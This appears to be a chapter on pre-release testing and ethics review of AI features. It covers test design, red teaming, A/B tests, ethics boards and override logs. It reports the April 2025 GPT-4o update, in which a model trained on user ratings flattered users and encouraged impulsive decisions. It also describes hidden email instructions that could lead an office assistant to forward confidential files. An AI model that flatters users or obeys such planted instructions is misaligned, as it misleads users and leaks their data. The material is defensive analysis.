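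The reviewer should then write down each serious harm as a situation with a required behaviour, such as "When an adult stranger asks a 14-year-old for a photo, the app shows no suggestions." The team then knows what to build, and a tester can later send that message and see what appears. If the reviewer writes only "The feature could endanger teenagers", the team could respond by just adding a sentence to the help page.

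## Testing the feature before release

A reviewer first writes down how the reply-suggestion feature must behave when an adult stranger asks a 14-year-old for a photo. A tester can then turn that requirement into a release test that tries many versions of the situation on the working feature.

### Turning a named harm into a test

The team first has to define the behaviour precisely enough that two people watching the same screen would agree on whether the feature passed. If the feature must show no suggestions when a stranger asks a teenager for a photo, testers can easily check that none appear, but the team still has to agree on what the terms mean. "Stranger" could mean an account the teenager has never written to, or one with which they share no friends. "Photo" could include a request to switch on the camera.

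The first set of test messages should include indirect requests such as "what do you look like lol", because adults who want pictures from children may not ask directly. It should also include requests in Spanish and requests that follow twenty friendly messages. A second set should contain harmless messages from strangers, such as a new teammate asking which bus to take, to measure how often the safeguard hides suggestions unnecessarily.

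The team should choose the measure and the threshold before anyone sees the results, because a team with a launch date can easily persuade itself that 2% is a low failure rate. The number of messages also matters. If a feature passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate *p* could still be as high as the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

at the usual 95% confidence level, which is roughly 3/*n*. After 300 clean tests, the rate could still be 1%. If teenagers received 100,000 such messages a month, the app could make up to 1,000 dangerous suggestions. Getting the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests, and even then the result applies only to messages like the ones in the set.

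Chatbot answers are harder to score because someone has to judge each one, and firms often give this job to another AI model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model, reports that people agreed with 75% of an AI grader's verdicts on whether statements were true, although OpenAI thought the grader was right in many of the disputed cases. Researchers at Microsoft have found that common ways of using AI graders can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. Reading the failures by hand helps. When OpenAI did this after GPT-5.5 got a low score on hateful content, it found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow.

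The tester then has to try the complete feature as well as the model. The model might answer a 14-year-old appropriately when it has the user's age, but the app might fail to supply it. Or a filter in the app might hide the model's bad suggestions. Testing the model alone shows how much depends on that filter, and testing the whole feature shows what users will see. OpenAI runs its standard safety tests on models without the surrounding safeguards, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of answers to under-18s with their extra protections switched on.

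Finally, the team has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the written instructions or the filter. The test set should include every failure the team has fixed. For example, OpenAI tested Astra against tricks that had worked on earlier models. Tests also become less useful as models improve. By 2025 OpenAI's models passed its standard set of forbidden requests almost perfectly, so the company could no longer use the set to tell whether a new model was safer, and it wrote a harder one.

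### What red teaming and A/B tests can reveal

In red teaming, people try to make a product behave badly. They aren't limited to a fixed set of messages, so they can pursue whatever looks promising. A red teamer working on the reply suggestions might notice that the safeguard fails when the stranger sends the request as a voice note. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of this work at Microsoft, describes it as imitating real attacks on whole systems, which goes further than testing the model on standard questions.

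One successful red-teaming attempt proves that a harm is possible, but it doesn't show how often the harm will occur. A week without a success proves little, because the result depends on who was trying and for how long. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed industry cases and research and found that even the meaning of "red-teaming" was unclear. They thought the practice could be useful, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater".

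Red teaming also takes skilled people, so most features won't get it. Microsoft's central red team ran just over 100 operations in 2025, about 50% more than the year before. The company counts nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews a year, so that is enough for about one feature in 25. Product teams and outside firms also do some adversarial testing.

An A/B test gives the new version to a small group of real users and compares them with people who still have the old one. The firm can see which version people prefer, how often they press the thumbs-down button and whether they come back. The test also covers the variety of what real people type, which no tester can imitate. But an A/B test is a small release, so the firm should run its safety tests first, as OpenAI says it does.

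Rare harms are hard to see in such a test. Suppose the old version gives a dangerous answer in one of every 10,000 conversations, and the new version doubles that rate. With 50,000 conversations on each side, the firm should expect about five dangerous answers from the old version and ten from the new one, a difference that chance could easily produce. The increase would be obvious only with something like a million conversations on each side, when the old version would give about 100 dangerous answers and the new one about 200.

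A bigger sample doesn't help if the firm measures the wrong thing. User ratings miss harm to people who don't use the feature, such as a classmate in a photo that a user retouches. Users may also like behaviour that harms them, as happened with ChatGPT in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered users far too much. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, describes in unusual detail how a review can go wrong.

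OpenAI shapes its models' behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the incident explains that a model can learn to exploit the quirks of its raters instead of giving better answers.

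The update contained other changes, including ones to memory and to how recent the model's data was. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked like an improvement. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The combined model then went through the company's normal review. Results from offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, including those on behaviour. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, plus some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. They largely did not cover sycophantic answers to ordinary people asking for advice.

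OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy. The company's published rules for its models already discouraged it, staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work was part of the release process yet.

The only warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off, but according to OpenAI the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Forced to choose between these impressions and two sets of good numbers, the company launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

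The rollback was quick:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded from early use and feedback that the behaviour was wrong; changed the model's written instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

Changing the instructions on Sunday night removed much of the problem before the old model was restored. The original instructions may also have contributed to the problem. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted their text, which told the model to "try to match the user's vibe". If that is accurate, testers who tried the model without its instructions would have seen different behaviour from what the public saw.

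#### A missed flaw or an ignored warning

According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, the version labelled "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but managers approved it because they prioritised engagement.

In both accounts, testers had doubts and the company gave the numbers more weight. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. If testers said only that something felt off, the review mostly failed to detect the flaw, because nobody had named it. If they said the model was sycophantic, the review worked and the company overrode it by launching. More tests would help in the first case, but in the second the company already had the finding it needed.

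Willison (2025), in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the human testers. In hindsight that is plainly right. It's less clear what rule OpenAI should have followed beforehand, since it doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they felt uneasy about half of all updates, blocking every one of those would stop a lot of good releases.

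OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality, deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence came from indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch.

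### Later launches under the new rules

The promised sycophancy test appeared in August 2025, in the safety report for GPT-5. OpenAI gave the models a fixed set of messages that resembled real ones and might elicit flattery. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers less often than GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

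OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. A model trained that way can learn to score well without improving much otherwise, so the drop in sycophancy with real users is the more convincing result. Still, the results are good evidence that the company developed a way to measure the failure and then changed the product.

In October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for conversations with people who show signs of a mental health crisis. Both became part of its review before each launch. By March 2026 it had added simulated users who keep a conversation going and react to what the model writes, because some problems emerge only in long exchanges. In August it added tests specifically for under-18s.

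Whether a bad result now stops a launch is another matter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), its report on the August update, both describe launches that went ahead with worse scores on these tests than the version they replaced. OpenAI publishes the share of acceptable answers. Turning that into the share of unacceptable ones makes the change easier to see:

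| Launch | Test | Unacceptable answers, old → new | A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Mental health | 5.6% → 11.7% | Slightly better, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Emotional reliance | 1.4% → 5.5% | Possibly worse, low confidence |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Self-harm, long conversations | 3.3% → 9.9% | No increase seen |

OpenAI called the first two changes slight, though on its own test one failure rate doubled and the other almost quadrupled. The third change was statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a similar launch in March, with worse results on self-harm in the offline tests but no increase in the A/B test. OpenAI launched in all these cases and said it would keep monitoring or investigating.

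There are reasons not to judge this too harshly. OpenAI builds these tests from conversations that earlier models handled badly, so the failure rates are far higher than in ordinary use. GPT-5.1 Instant was also much safer than the version from three months earlier, which gave unacceptable answers in about 75% of the mental health test. A rule that no score may fall would block nearly every update, because some of the dozen categories will get worse by chance.

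OpenAI relied on A/B tests again a year after they had given it misleading results. This time the tests measured harmful answers instead of user satisfaction, which is an improvement. But the numbers are still small, and OpenAI warned that the GPT-5.1 results had wide margins of error. When a harm is rare and a test designed to find it shows a clear increase, a small A/B test that shows no increase is weak evidence to the contrary.

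The reports compare these scores with those of earlier models but don't give a minimum score that a new model must reach to launch. The reports for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 also give no sycophancy score, so it's unclear whether OpenAI still uses that test to make decisions. OpenAI writes such a report only for a model it releases, so a version held back under the new rule would not appear in one.

Launching Astra in September 2026 required no such trade-off because the model did at least as well as its predecessor on all the safety tests. Before letting staff use the model, OpenAI also required it to pass a set of tests that check whether it stays within its instructions, so some tests can now block a model even inside the company. These tests guard against a model taking damaging actions on its own, but not against an unhealthy personality.

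### Two examples from Microsoft

Microsoft's 2026 transparency report describes two products that changed during testing. The company chose both examples and wrote both accounts, so they show what its process can do in favorable cases.

MAI-Image-1, which makes pictures from written descriptions, went through five rounds of tests before its release in autumn 2025:

1. Testers tried the model with no filters, and it produced some harmful images, especially when they disguised their requests.
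2. The team switched on filters for the requests and for the finished pictures. They caught most of the problems.
3. Testers ran the company's own collection of hostile requests. A few mild or ambiguous pictures got through, so the team added more detectors.
4. They repeated the exercise with a public set of tests. The improved filters blocked more images, and the remaining cases were highly ambiguous.
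5. A separate check for child safety found that the model sometimes drew children nobody had asked for, for example in response to "people jumping on a trampoline".

After the last round, the team made the child-safety filter more sensitive. It then blocked more pictures, including some harmless ones, and Microsoft decided the added protection was worth it.

These filters usually score each picture and block those above a certain level. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 pictures are dangerous. At one setting, the filter might block 15 dangerous pictures and 50 harmless ones. At a stricter setting, it might block 19 dangerous pictures and 400 harmless ones. Testing can produce these numbers, but somebody has to decide whether blocking four more dangerous pictures justifies blocking 350 more harmless ones. Microsoft doesn't publish its numbers, so outsiders can't judge its choice.

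For the next version, MAI-Image-2, staff reviewed more than 2,000 generated pictures. They found very few that might be harmful, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy, and no sexualised picture of a child got past the filters. By the earlier formula, though, 2,000 clean results are consistent with a failure rate of up to about one in 670. Even a rate below that could produce many failures, because a popular image generator makes millions of pictures.

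The team rated the risk as low and kept the existing safeguards. But Microsoft tested the model again before offering it to other developers through its Foundry platform, and added further protections based on the results, including stricter filtering of images of children. Safeguards that looked sufficient for the model were apparently not enough for that product, which is a good reason to test both.

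#### Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork sends emails and arranges meetings for office workers, so the greater danger lies in its actions. One risk Microsoft identified was hidden instructions. An attacker could put a sentence in an email telling the assistant to forward confidential files, and the assistant might follow it while summarising the inbox. The team tested Cowork against hidden instructions and attempts to talk it out of its rules. They also checked for harmful content and whether the assistant stuck to its task.

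The team added several safeguards to reduce the risks it had measured. Cowork warns the user when it detects a possible hidden instruction, and approval prompts give the user a chance to stop an attack that Cowork misses. A tester can easily check whether these prompts appear.

The exception for permission given in the original request is worth testing separately. A tester could hide a simulated attacker's instruction in one of the morning's emails, tell Cowork to answer them all, and see whether it treats that general permission as covering the hidden instruction. People who see forty permission prompts a day may also start approving them without reading them, which testing the software alone won't show.

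Microsoft writes that the results showed "a higher degree of resistance", but doesn't say compared with what. It doesn't give attack success rates from before and after the prompts. The account makes it plausible that testing shaped the safeguards, but readers can't tell how much safer the safeguards made the product.

#### Evidence the company didn't choose

In February 2026, the computer scientist Damon McCoy told a New Mexico court that Meta had released its short-video and chatbot features without proper testing (Hughes, 2026, *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*). McCoy based this on the company's internal documents.

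On the same day, Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reported on an unreleased product that had done badly in tests. The test results may have kept Meta from releasing it, or Meta may have dropped or delayed it for some other reason.

### Harms that nobody thought to measure

The main objection to release tests is that they find only the harms someone has thought to measure. A firm can pass 5,000 tests and launch with confidence because nobody wrote the tests that would have exposed the problem. Good results may even make things worse by outweighing a tester's doubts. OpenAI accepts much of this, writing that its tests "won't catch everything" and that real use helps it spot subtle problems.

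The GPT-4o case is a weaker example of this than it first appears, because OpenAI had thought of the harm but hadn't built a test for it. Sycophancy was a known danger with its own passage in the company's rules, as an expert told Fortune before the rollback was complete. A firm can prevent that kind of gap with fairly little effort by marking every item in its written rules and the reviewer's list of harms that has no test. For the reply suggestions, it would check that somebody has also tested what appears when a friend writes "I don't want to be here anymore".

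The best way to find harms that really are new is to let people explore the product without a script and then turn what they find into a test. Microsoft has automated part of the second step with software that takes a definition of a risk, writes test questions and scores the answers. Specialists check the process. In 2026 Microsoft released ASSERT, a free tool that does something similar with a written description of how a product should behave.

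Exploratory testing also has limits. Testers who resemble each other will overlook the same things, and an hour with a chatbot won't show how it affects a lonely person over three months. OpenAI tested for sycophancy only after the public had encountered the problem, even though its testers had sensed beforehand that something was wrong.

Within days, OpenAI could have turned that unease into a measurement. It could have collected the conversations that had felt wrong, written 200 more in which a user describes a reckless plan or a false belief, and counted how often the old and new versions endorsed the plan or belief. If the old version had done so 20 times and the new one 70 times, managers could have weighed that increase against the A/B results. If the counts had been about the same, they could have launched with fewer misgivings. Someone would have needed the authority to delay the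 update until the test was finished.

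## Ethics boards and the power to stop a launch

A company can launch a feature even after a reviewer identifies a serious flaw, as OpenAI did when it released its April 2025 update despite its testers' doubts. Whether a finding leads to action depends on who can delay a release, and under what conditions. Some organisations have given an ethics board some of that power. Little public information exists about most of these boards, but there is enough to compare three: a committee that advises an English police force, the former board of a company that sells police equipment, and a panel that reviews research proposals at Stanford University.

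| | West Midlands Police | Axon | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the board sees | Data projects, from first ideas to finished tools | Plans that the company chooses to share | Research proposals and researchers' statements about risks |
| When it sees them | At quarterly meetings, usually before use | Before an announcement, under the company's own principles | Before the researchers get their grant |
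| What the public sees | Minutes and most papers | Reports on some proposals | Overall results |
| What depends on the board | Formally nothing | Formally nothing | The grant, which requires a completed review |

### A police committee that publishes its minutes

West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and the surrounding area, set up a data lab in 2018. The lab's work includes building models that predict which offenders will go on to commit serious crimes. A year later the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force, created a committee of volunteers with backgrounds in law, computer science, ethics and community work. The committee gives independent advice to the commissioner and the chief constable under the commissioner's *West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019). It can recommend approving a project, approving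 it with minor or major changes, or rejecting it, and it can ask for more information. The chief constable makes the decision, and the committee has no budget or powers of its own.

*A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (Oswald, 2022) counts 18 projects that the committee reviewed between April 2019 and September 2020. *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to the committee's advice. It draws on interviews with ten committee members, six people from the police and the lab, and ten community representatives, as well as the minutes, which were public for 19 of the 20 meetings. Marion Oswald has chaired the committee since it began, so the 2024 study isn't an independent evaluation, although it contains plenty of criticism.

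The clearest case of a stopped project is a national police programme's model for predicting who would commit a gun or knife offence in the next two years. Its developers reported 54% accuracy, and the committee repeatedly told them this wasn't good enough. The developers then found an error in the code, and the true figure was much lower. They shelved the project, partly because of the committee's objections.

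The committee also changed a model that predicts serious reoffending. Members worried about the use of stop-and-search records, since officers stop some ethnic groups far more often than others. The lab removed records of searches that had found nothing, and its briefing papers confirm the change. Members also asked whether the remaining data could reveal someone's ethnicity indirectly. The lab ran a statistical test and reported that the data could not.

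The claim that the committee caught another problem with the same model has weaker support. One member credited the committee with keeping out data on people whom the police had suspected but never charged. But the minutes and briefing papers suggest that neither the original model nor its first rebuilt version had included such people. The lab proposed adding data on suspects in 2022 and was still discussing this with the committee in June 2024.

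The committee seems to have missed a problem in an evaluation presented to it in November 2022, which gave the model's accuracy as 92% but its precision as 38%. Precision is the share of people the model flagged who went on to commit a serious crime, so the model was wrong about 62 of every 100 people it flagged. Accuracy was high because most offenders never commit such a crime, and the model correctly did not flag most of them. Precision had fallen since the first tests, but the minutes record no comment from the committee on this. The first results from a 2022 rebuild of the model showed much better precision.

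#### How far the police followed the advice

No public document lists what the police did about each recommendation, and the people Oswald and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how well the police followed the advice. A police representative could not think of a recommendation they had ignored. A committee member thought the lab sometimes made revisions that didn't address the problem. Another police representative complained that staff were leaving finished tools unused while they waited for the committee's permission, which they didn't need, so the committee's advice was working almost like a veto on those tools.

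The committee also affects projects it never sees, and a count of the problems it catches leaves out this deterrent effect. A member of the lab described telling colleagues that the lab wouldn't be prepared to defend a proposal in its current form to the committee.

Members often lacked information about how officers would use a tool. According to minutes from the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2019), the committee had asked for far more context on the reoffending model, and a chief inspector came to the next meeting to answer questions. The minutes from two years later record a similar complaint. Members often heard nothing more about a project after approving it, because there is no rule on when a project must return to the committee. One member hoped that the projects they had stopped hearing about were dormant, but was not confident that they were.

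The lab also complained that the committee sometimes chose a standard recommendation without explaining it. Staff who had been sent out of the room for the discussion had to infer the reasons from the minutes, and a few times they worked on the wrong concern.

### Axon's board and the Taser drones

Axon makes Tasers and most of the body cameras that American police wear. A board of outside experts advised it on ethics for several years. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board's advice with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and with the withdrawal of a tool that collected social media data.

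In spring 2022 Axon asked the board about a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, for situations where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against it. Members knew the company might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible trial would need.

On 2 June, shortly after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much larger plan. It wanted to station armed drones in schools and other public places and link them to cameras with AI surveillance. Barry Friedman, a former chair of the board, told The Markup that he had begged chief executive Rick Smith not to go public without consulting the board, "as our operating principles required" (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). Four days after the announcement, nine of the twelve members resigned.

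MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported that Axon halted the plan. Smith had argued that the drones could save lives and that the public should discuss the idea. The resignations probably put more pressure on the company than the vote had, but members can apply that pressure only once. Those who left also lost their insight into Axon's plans, which they had considered one of the board's main benefits. Axon later bought a company that makes military drones.

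The facial recognition decision didn't last either. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that check faces against watch lists of about 7,000 people, according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. Smith said the technology had become much more accurate since 2019. He may be right, and a board's objection shouldn't bind a company if the facts change. Friedman wanted Axon to publish its evaluations so that others could see whether the technology had improved enough to answer the board's objection.

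Smith also called the Edmonton trial "early-stage field research" and said it wasn't a product launch. About 50 officers were wearing the cameras in public. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment on the day the trial was announced. If a firm's review rules apply only to launches, a team can avoid them by calling its launch a pilot, so the rules should cover any use on real people.

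### Stanford's condition for a grant

American universities have boards that protect people who take part in research, but those boards generally don't consider what a finished technology could do to everyone else. Stanford created its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill that gap. In several rounds of grants, the university's AI institute required researchers to go through the review to receive funding.

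The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. According to *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021), the panel's most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the absence of affected people from the research plan, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who took part in the evaluation, 58% felt the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to use it again.

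Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review* page gives 95% confidence intervals of 37% to 77% for the first figure and 87% to 100% for the second. Intervals that wide are consistent with about 26 respondents, 15 of whom reported an influence. The researchers judged their own projects, and nobody compared those projects with similar ones that had skipped the review. They may also have been reluctant to criticise a process that their next grant depended on. Still, the result is more informative than a count of completed reviews, and many of the researchers evidently did not regard the review as a formality.

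By late 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, involving over 250 researchers and $67 million, according to Stanford HAI's *Response NSF RFI Research Ethics* (2024). Because grants required the review, it covered every funded project in those programmes, and it took place while plans were still easy to change.

AI conferences review work much later, when the research is finished. In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the largest, conditionally accepted several papers and rejected one on ethical grounds. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) notes that earlier studies each covered a single round of such reviews and didn't establish whether the reviews shape research.

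### What carries over to small launches

A company can't use boards like these to review every feature. The West Midlands committee reviewed about one project a month. At that pace, it would take about two centuries to complete the generative AI reviews that Microsoft counts in one year. Quarterly meetings are also too slow, because a finished feature would wait more than six weeks on average for the next one, which may be longer than the team spent building it.

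A board is more useful for setting rules and precedents. If it decides that an app shouldn't suggest replies when an adult stranger messages a teenager, reviewers can apply that decision to dozens of features. The board can also take the few cases that reviewers can't settle, much as Microsoft separates its sensitive-use reviews from the rest.

The incentives carry over less well. The West Midlands committee is backed by an elected official and publishes its minutes, which may explain why some staff treated its advice as binding. Axon's board depended on the goodwill of the company it advised. Stanford's panel had influence over researchers because they needed its approval to receive grants, but a product team already has its budget, so the closest equivalent in a firm is permission to release.

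Some lessons apply to organizations of any size. Reviewers need to hear from the people who will use or promote a feature, because the engineers may not know what those people plan to do with it. Reviewers also have to explain their recommendations, or the team may fix the wrong thing. And each project needs a set date to come back for review.

### Four kinds of authority inside a firm

Suppose a messaging app's reply suggestions are due to launch tomorrow. In tests of 300 chats where an adult stranger asked a 14-year-old for a photo, the app still suggested replies in 12. The reviewer thinks the launch should wait. Whether it does depends on the kind of authority the firm has given the reviewer.

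If the reviewer can only advise, the product owner reads the objection and decides. This is quick, and it leaves the decision with someone who knows the feature's benefits as well as its risks. But the owner's bonus may depend on launching, and the owner can ignore the advice without replying to it or facing any penalty.

A required signature lets the reviewer block a launch, so the owner has to talk to them. But a reviewer who signs forty forms a week may stop reading them, and the owner may be able to get around a refusal, for example by asking a more agreeable colleague to sign. A signature also means little if the signer hasn't seen the results. On Google's Street View project, a manager approved a design document before anyone had written it.

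A veto with an appeal lets the reviewer stop a launch unless a named executive overrules the decision. The executive has to read the objection and take responsibility for going ahead. The appeal also protects the firm against overcautious reviewers, who have a reason to block too many launches because they get the blame if a feature harms a child but no credit if a harmless feature launches on time. The veto fails if the executive always sides with the product team, since reviewers will then stop objecting.

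The last kind is a rule that blocks the release until the feature meets a condition the firm set in advance. For example, the release software could require 3,000 test chats without a single suggestion. The firm chose the condition when there was less pressure, so nobody has to win an argument the night before the launch. A junior reviewer can apply the rule as effectively as a senior one.

Of the four, a blocking rule works best against harms the firm already knows about, but it does nothing about a harm nobody has written a condition for. For example, a tester may feel that a chatbot has become oddly flattering but have no failed test to point to. In such cases, a reviewer needs the power to hold a launch briefly, perhaps for two working days, while someone finds a way to measure the suspected problem. If the measurement finds nothing, the launch goes ahead. Limiting the number of holds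 per reviewer would discourage reviewers from using them for minor complaints.

Some police in the West Midlands had a more basic objection to strong reviewers: they thought the committee had strayed into decisions that belonged to the chief constable, such as whether to use drones at all. Companies have the same argument about who should decide what to build. The case for letting a product owner decide alone is weaker, though, because the chief constable answers to an elected commissioner and the courts, while a product owner may answer only to someone with the same launch targets.

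### What product managers can do without incentives

The product owner in these examples is usually a product manager, who sets a team's priorities and coordinates its engineers and designers. Colleagues often see product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether an ethical concern gets attention. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 US product managers for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* and surveyed 303 people in product jobs, about half of them product managers. The interviewees saw themselves more as guardrails, meaning that they upheld standards from above but didn't feel free to set their own.

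Some assumed another team had dealt with the ethics. One said he trusted that his colleagues had already approved a tool as responsible. If engineers leave the question to the product manager and the product manager leaves it to a reviewer who can only advise, nobody has made a decision.

About 80% of survey respondents reported at least one responsible practice with generative AI:

| Practice | Respondents who reported it |
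|---|---|
| Considering and protecting data privacy | 47% |
| Asking about the data or model to find its limits | 38% |
| Documenting data or models | 31% |
| Testing for bias | 30% |
| Auditing AI tools | 25% |
| Adversarial testing or red teaming | 14% |

Protecting privacy and documenting a system were the only practices without a statistically significant link to clear incentives. So a product manager whose firm offers no reward for caution can still keep customers' messages out of an outside model, ask the supplier what the model was tested on, and write down the answers. These three steps take little money and no permission. Bias tests, audits and red teaming usually need other people's time, and managers reported them more often where incentives were clear.

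Leadership commitment, written principles and a policy on generative AI were each associated with more of every practice. The strongest association was between having a policy and doing adversarial testing, which the abstract describes as up to fourteen times more likely with a policy. But that figure, 14.44, is an odds ratio, which overstates how much more likely a practice is unless the practice is rare. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, an odds ratio of 14.44 would mean that about 43% of people with a policy did, making it between eight and nine times as common. The policy also may not cause the testing, since a company that cares about safety is likely to have both a policy and a red team.

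Smith and colleagues list delaying a product among the actions that need support from the organisation. Their survey had no question about this, so it can't show how often product managers delay products. The interviews suggest why they might not. One manager said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", and that stopping people without telling them how to proceed would be a disaster for the company.

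The interviewees' answers are self-reported. Google funded the research, and a large technology company in California circulated the call for interviewees, who may have been unusually interested in the subject. The main finding is still plausible and fits the wider research that Deng and colleagues reviewed, in which this work had become more routine while support from employers remained uneven. A firm can expect product managers to describe a feature honestly and pass on a concern, but it shouldn't expect them to stop their own launches unless it changes what they get promoted for.

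### Meta's approved rules for chatbots

A firm can have written standards and signatures from several departments and still approve something harmful. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. Staff and contractors used it to decide what chatbot behaviour was acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. The standards allowed a chatbot to engage a child in romantic or sensual conversations, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

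Meta confirmed the document was genuine. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were mistaken and inconsistent with the company's policies, and Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them. Later that month, the company said it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers. In January 2026, it announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

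A reviewer who checked a chatbot against the original standards would have passed a romantic reply to a 13-year-old, and so would a release test scored by those standards. More tests or approvals of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because they would all have applied the same rule.

If the passage was a mistake, as Meta says, several departments signed a very long document without noticing a few sentences that would alarm almost any parent. Having someone read all the examples about children separately would probably have been enough to find them. If the approvers read and accepted the passage, closer reading wouldn't have changed anything. The firm would have needed an objection from someone with no stake in the product, or the knowledge that outsiders would see the rules. Meta dropped the passage as soon as a journalist asked about it, which suggests that publishing the rules on minors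 would have been an effective check.

Internal messages filed in court offer some evidence of how Meta handled objections to its chatbots. New Mexico's attorney general filed them in a child safety lawsuit against the company, and Reuters described them in January 2026. Child safety staff had objected in early 2024 to chatbots designed for romantic conversation. In one message, an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for controls to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that leaders of the AI group had refused, citing a decision by chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Meta replied that the state had selected documents misleadingly, and that they showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users.

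The state chose these messages to support its case, and they don't show whether anyone objected to the passage in the content standards. If the employee's account is accurate, though, the staff had found a risk and proposed a specific remedy, and an executive overrode them. The public learned of the disagreement about two years later, because of a lawsuit.

### Recording objections and overrides

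A firm shouldn't need a lawsuit to find out who objected to a feature and who decided to launch it anyway. Oswald and colleagues recommend that the West Midlands police keep an audit trail showing how the lab responded to each recommendation and when each project must return. A company could do the same with a log that has one entry for every serious concern. For the reply suggestions, an entry might look like this:

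| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Feature and version | Reply suggestions, version 3, with the model installed on 4 May |
| Concern, in the reviewer's own words | "The app offers replies when an adult stranger asks a 14-year-old for a photo" |
| Evidence | Suggestions appeared in 12 of 300 test chats |
| What would settle it | No suggestions in 3,000 test chats |
| Dates | Raised on 6 May, answered on 8 May, launch planned for 9 May |
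| The team's answer | A better filter will be ready in two weeks |
| Decision and reason | A named vice-president approved the launch because of a marketing campaign |
| Return date | 23 May, to test the new filter |
| What happened | Test results, complaints and any harm to users, added later |

One benefit of the log is that a vice-president who has to write "marketing campaign" beside a danger to children may see how weak that reason looks and decide to wait.

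The reviewer's own wording matters because a product team's summary can describe a danger to children as "an edge case in teen messaging". In the West Midlands, one police representative described rewriting or refusing to accept a committee outcome because its language was inaccurate. The representative may have been right, but a log should keep the original wording with the correction beside it.

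The log also has to include objections that the reviewer withdrew, with the reason. If the entry is deleted, nobody can tell whether the reviewer withdrew the concern because a new test disproved it or because a manager pressured them. If a feature launches with an objection unanswered, the firm should record an override. Otherwise managers could keep overrides out of the log by not replying.

With such a log, a firm can calculate how often its reviews lead to action. Suppose reviewers raise 40 serious concerns in a year and tests disprove six. Of the remaining 34, the firm fixes, delays or cancels the feature in 22 cases, managers overrule nine, and three launches go ahead before anyone replies. The action rate is 22 out of 34, or 65%, and the other 12 cases count as overrides. If the firm had left out the three unanswered concerns, it would have reported 71%.

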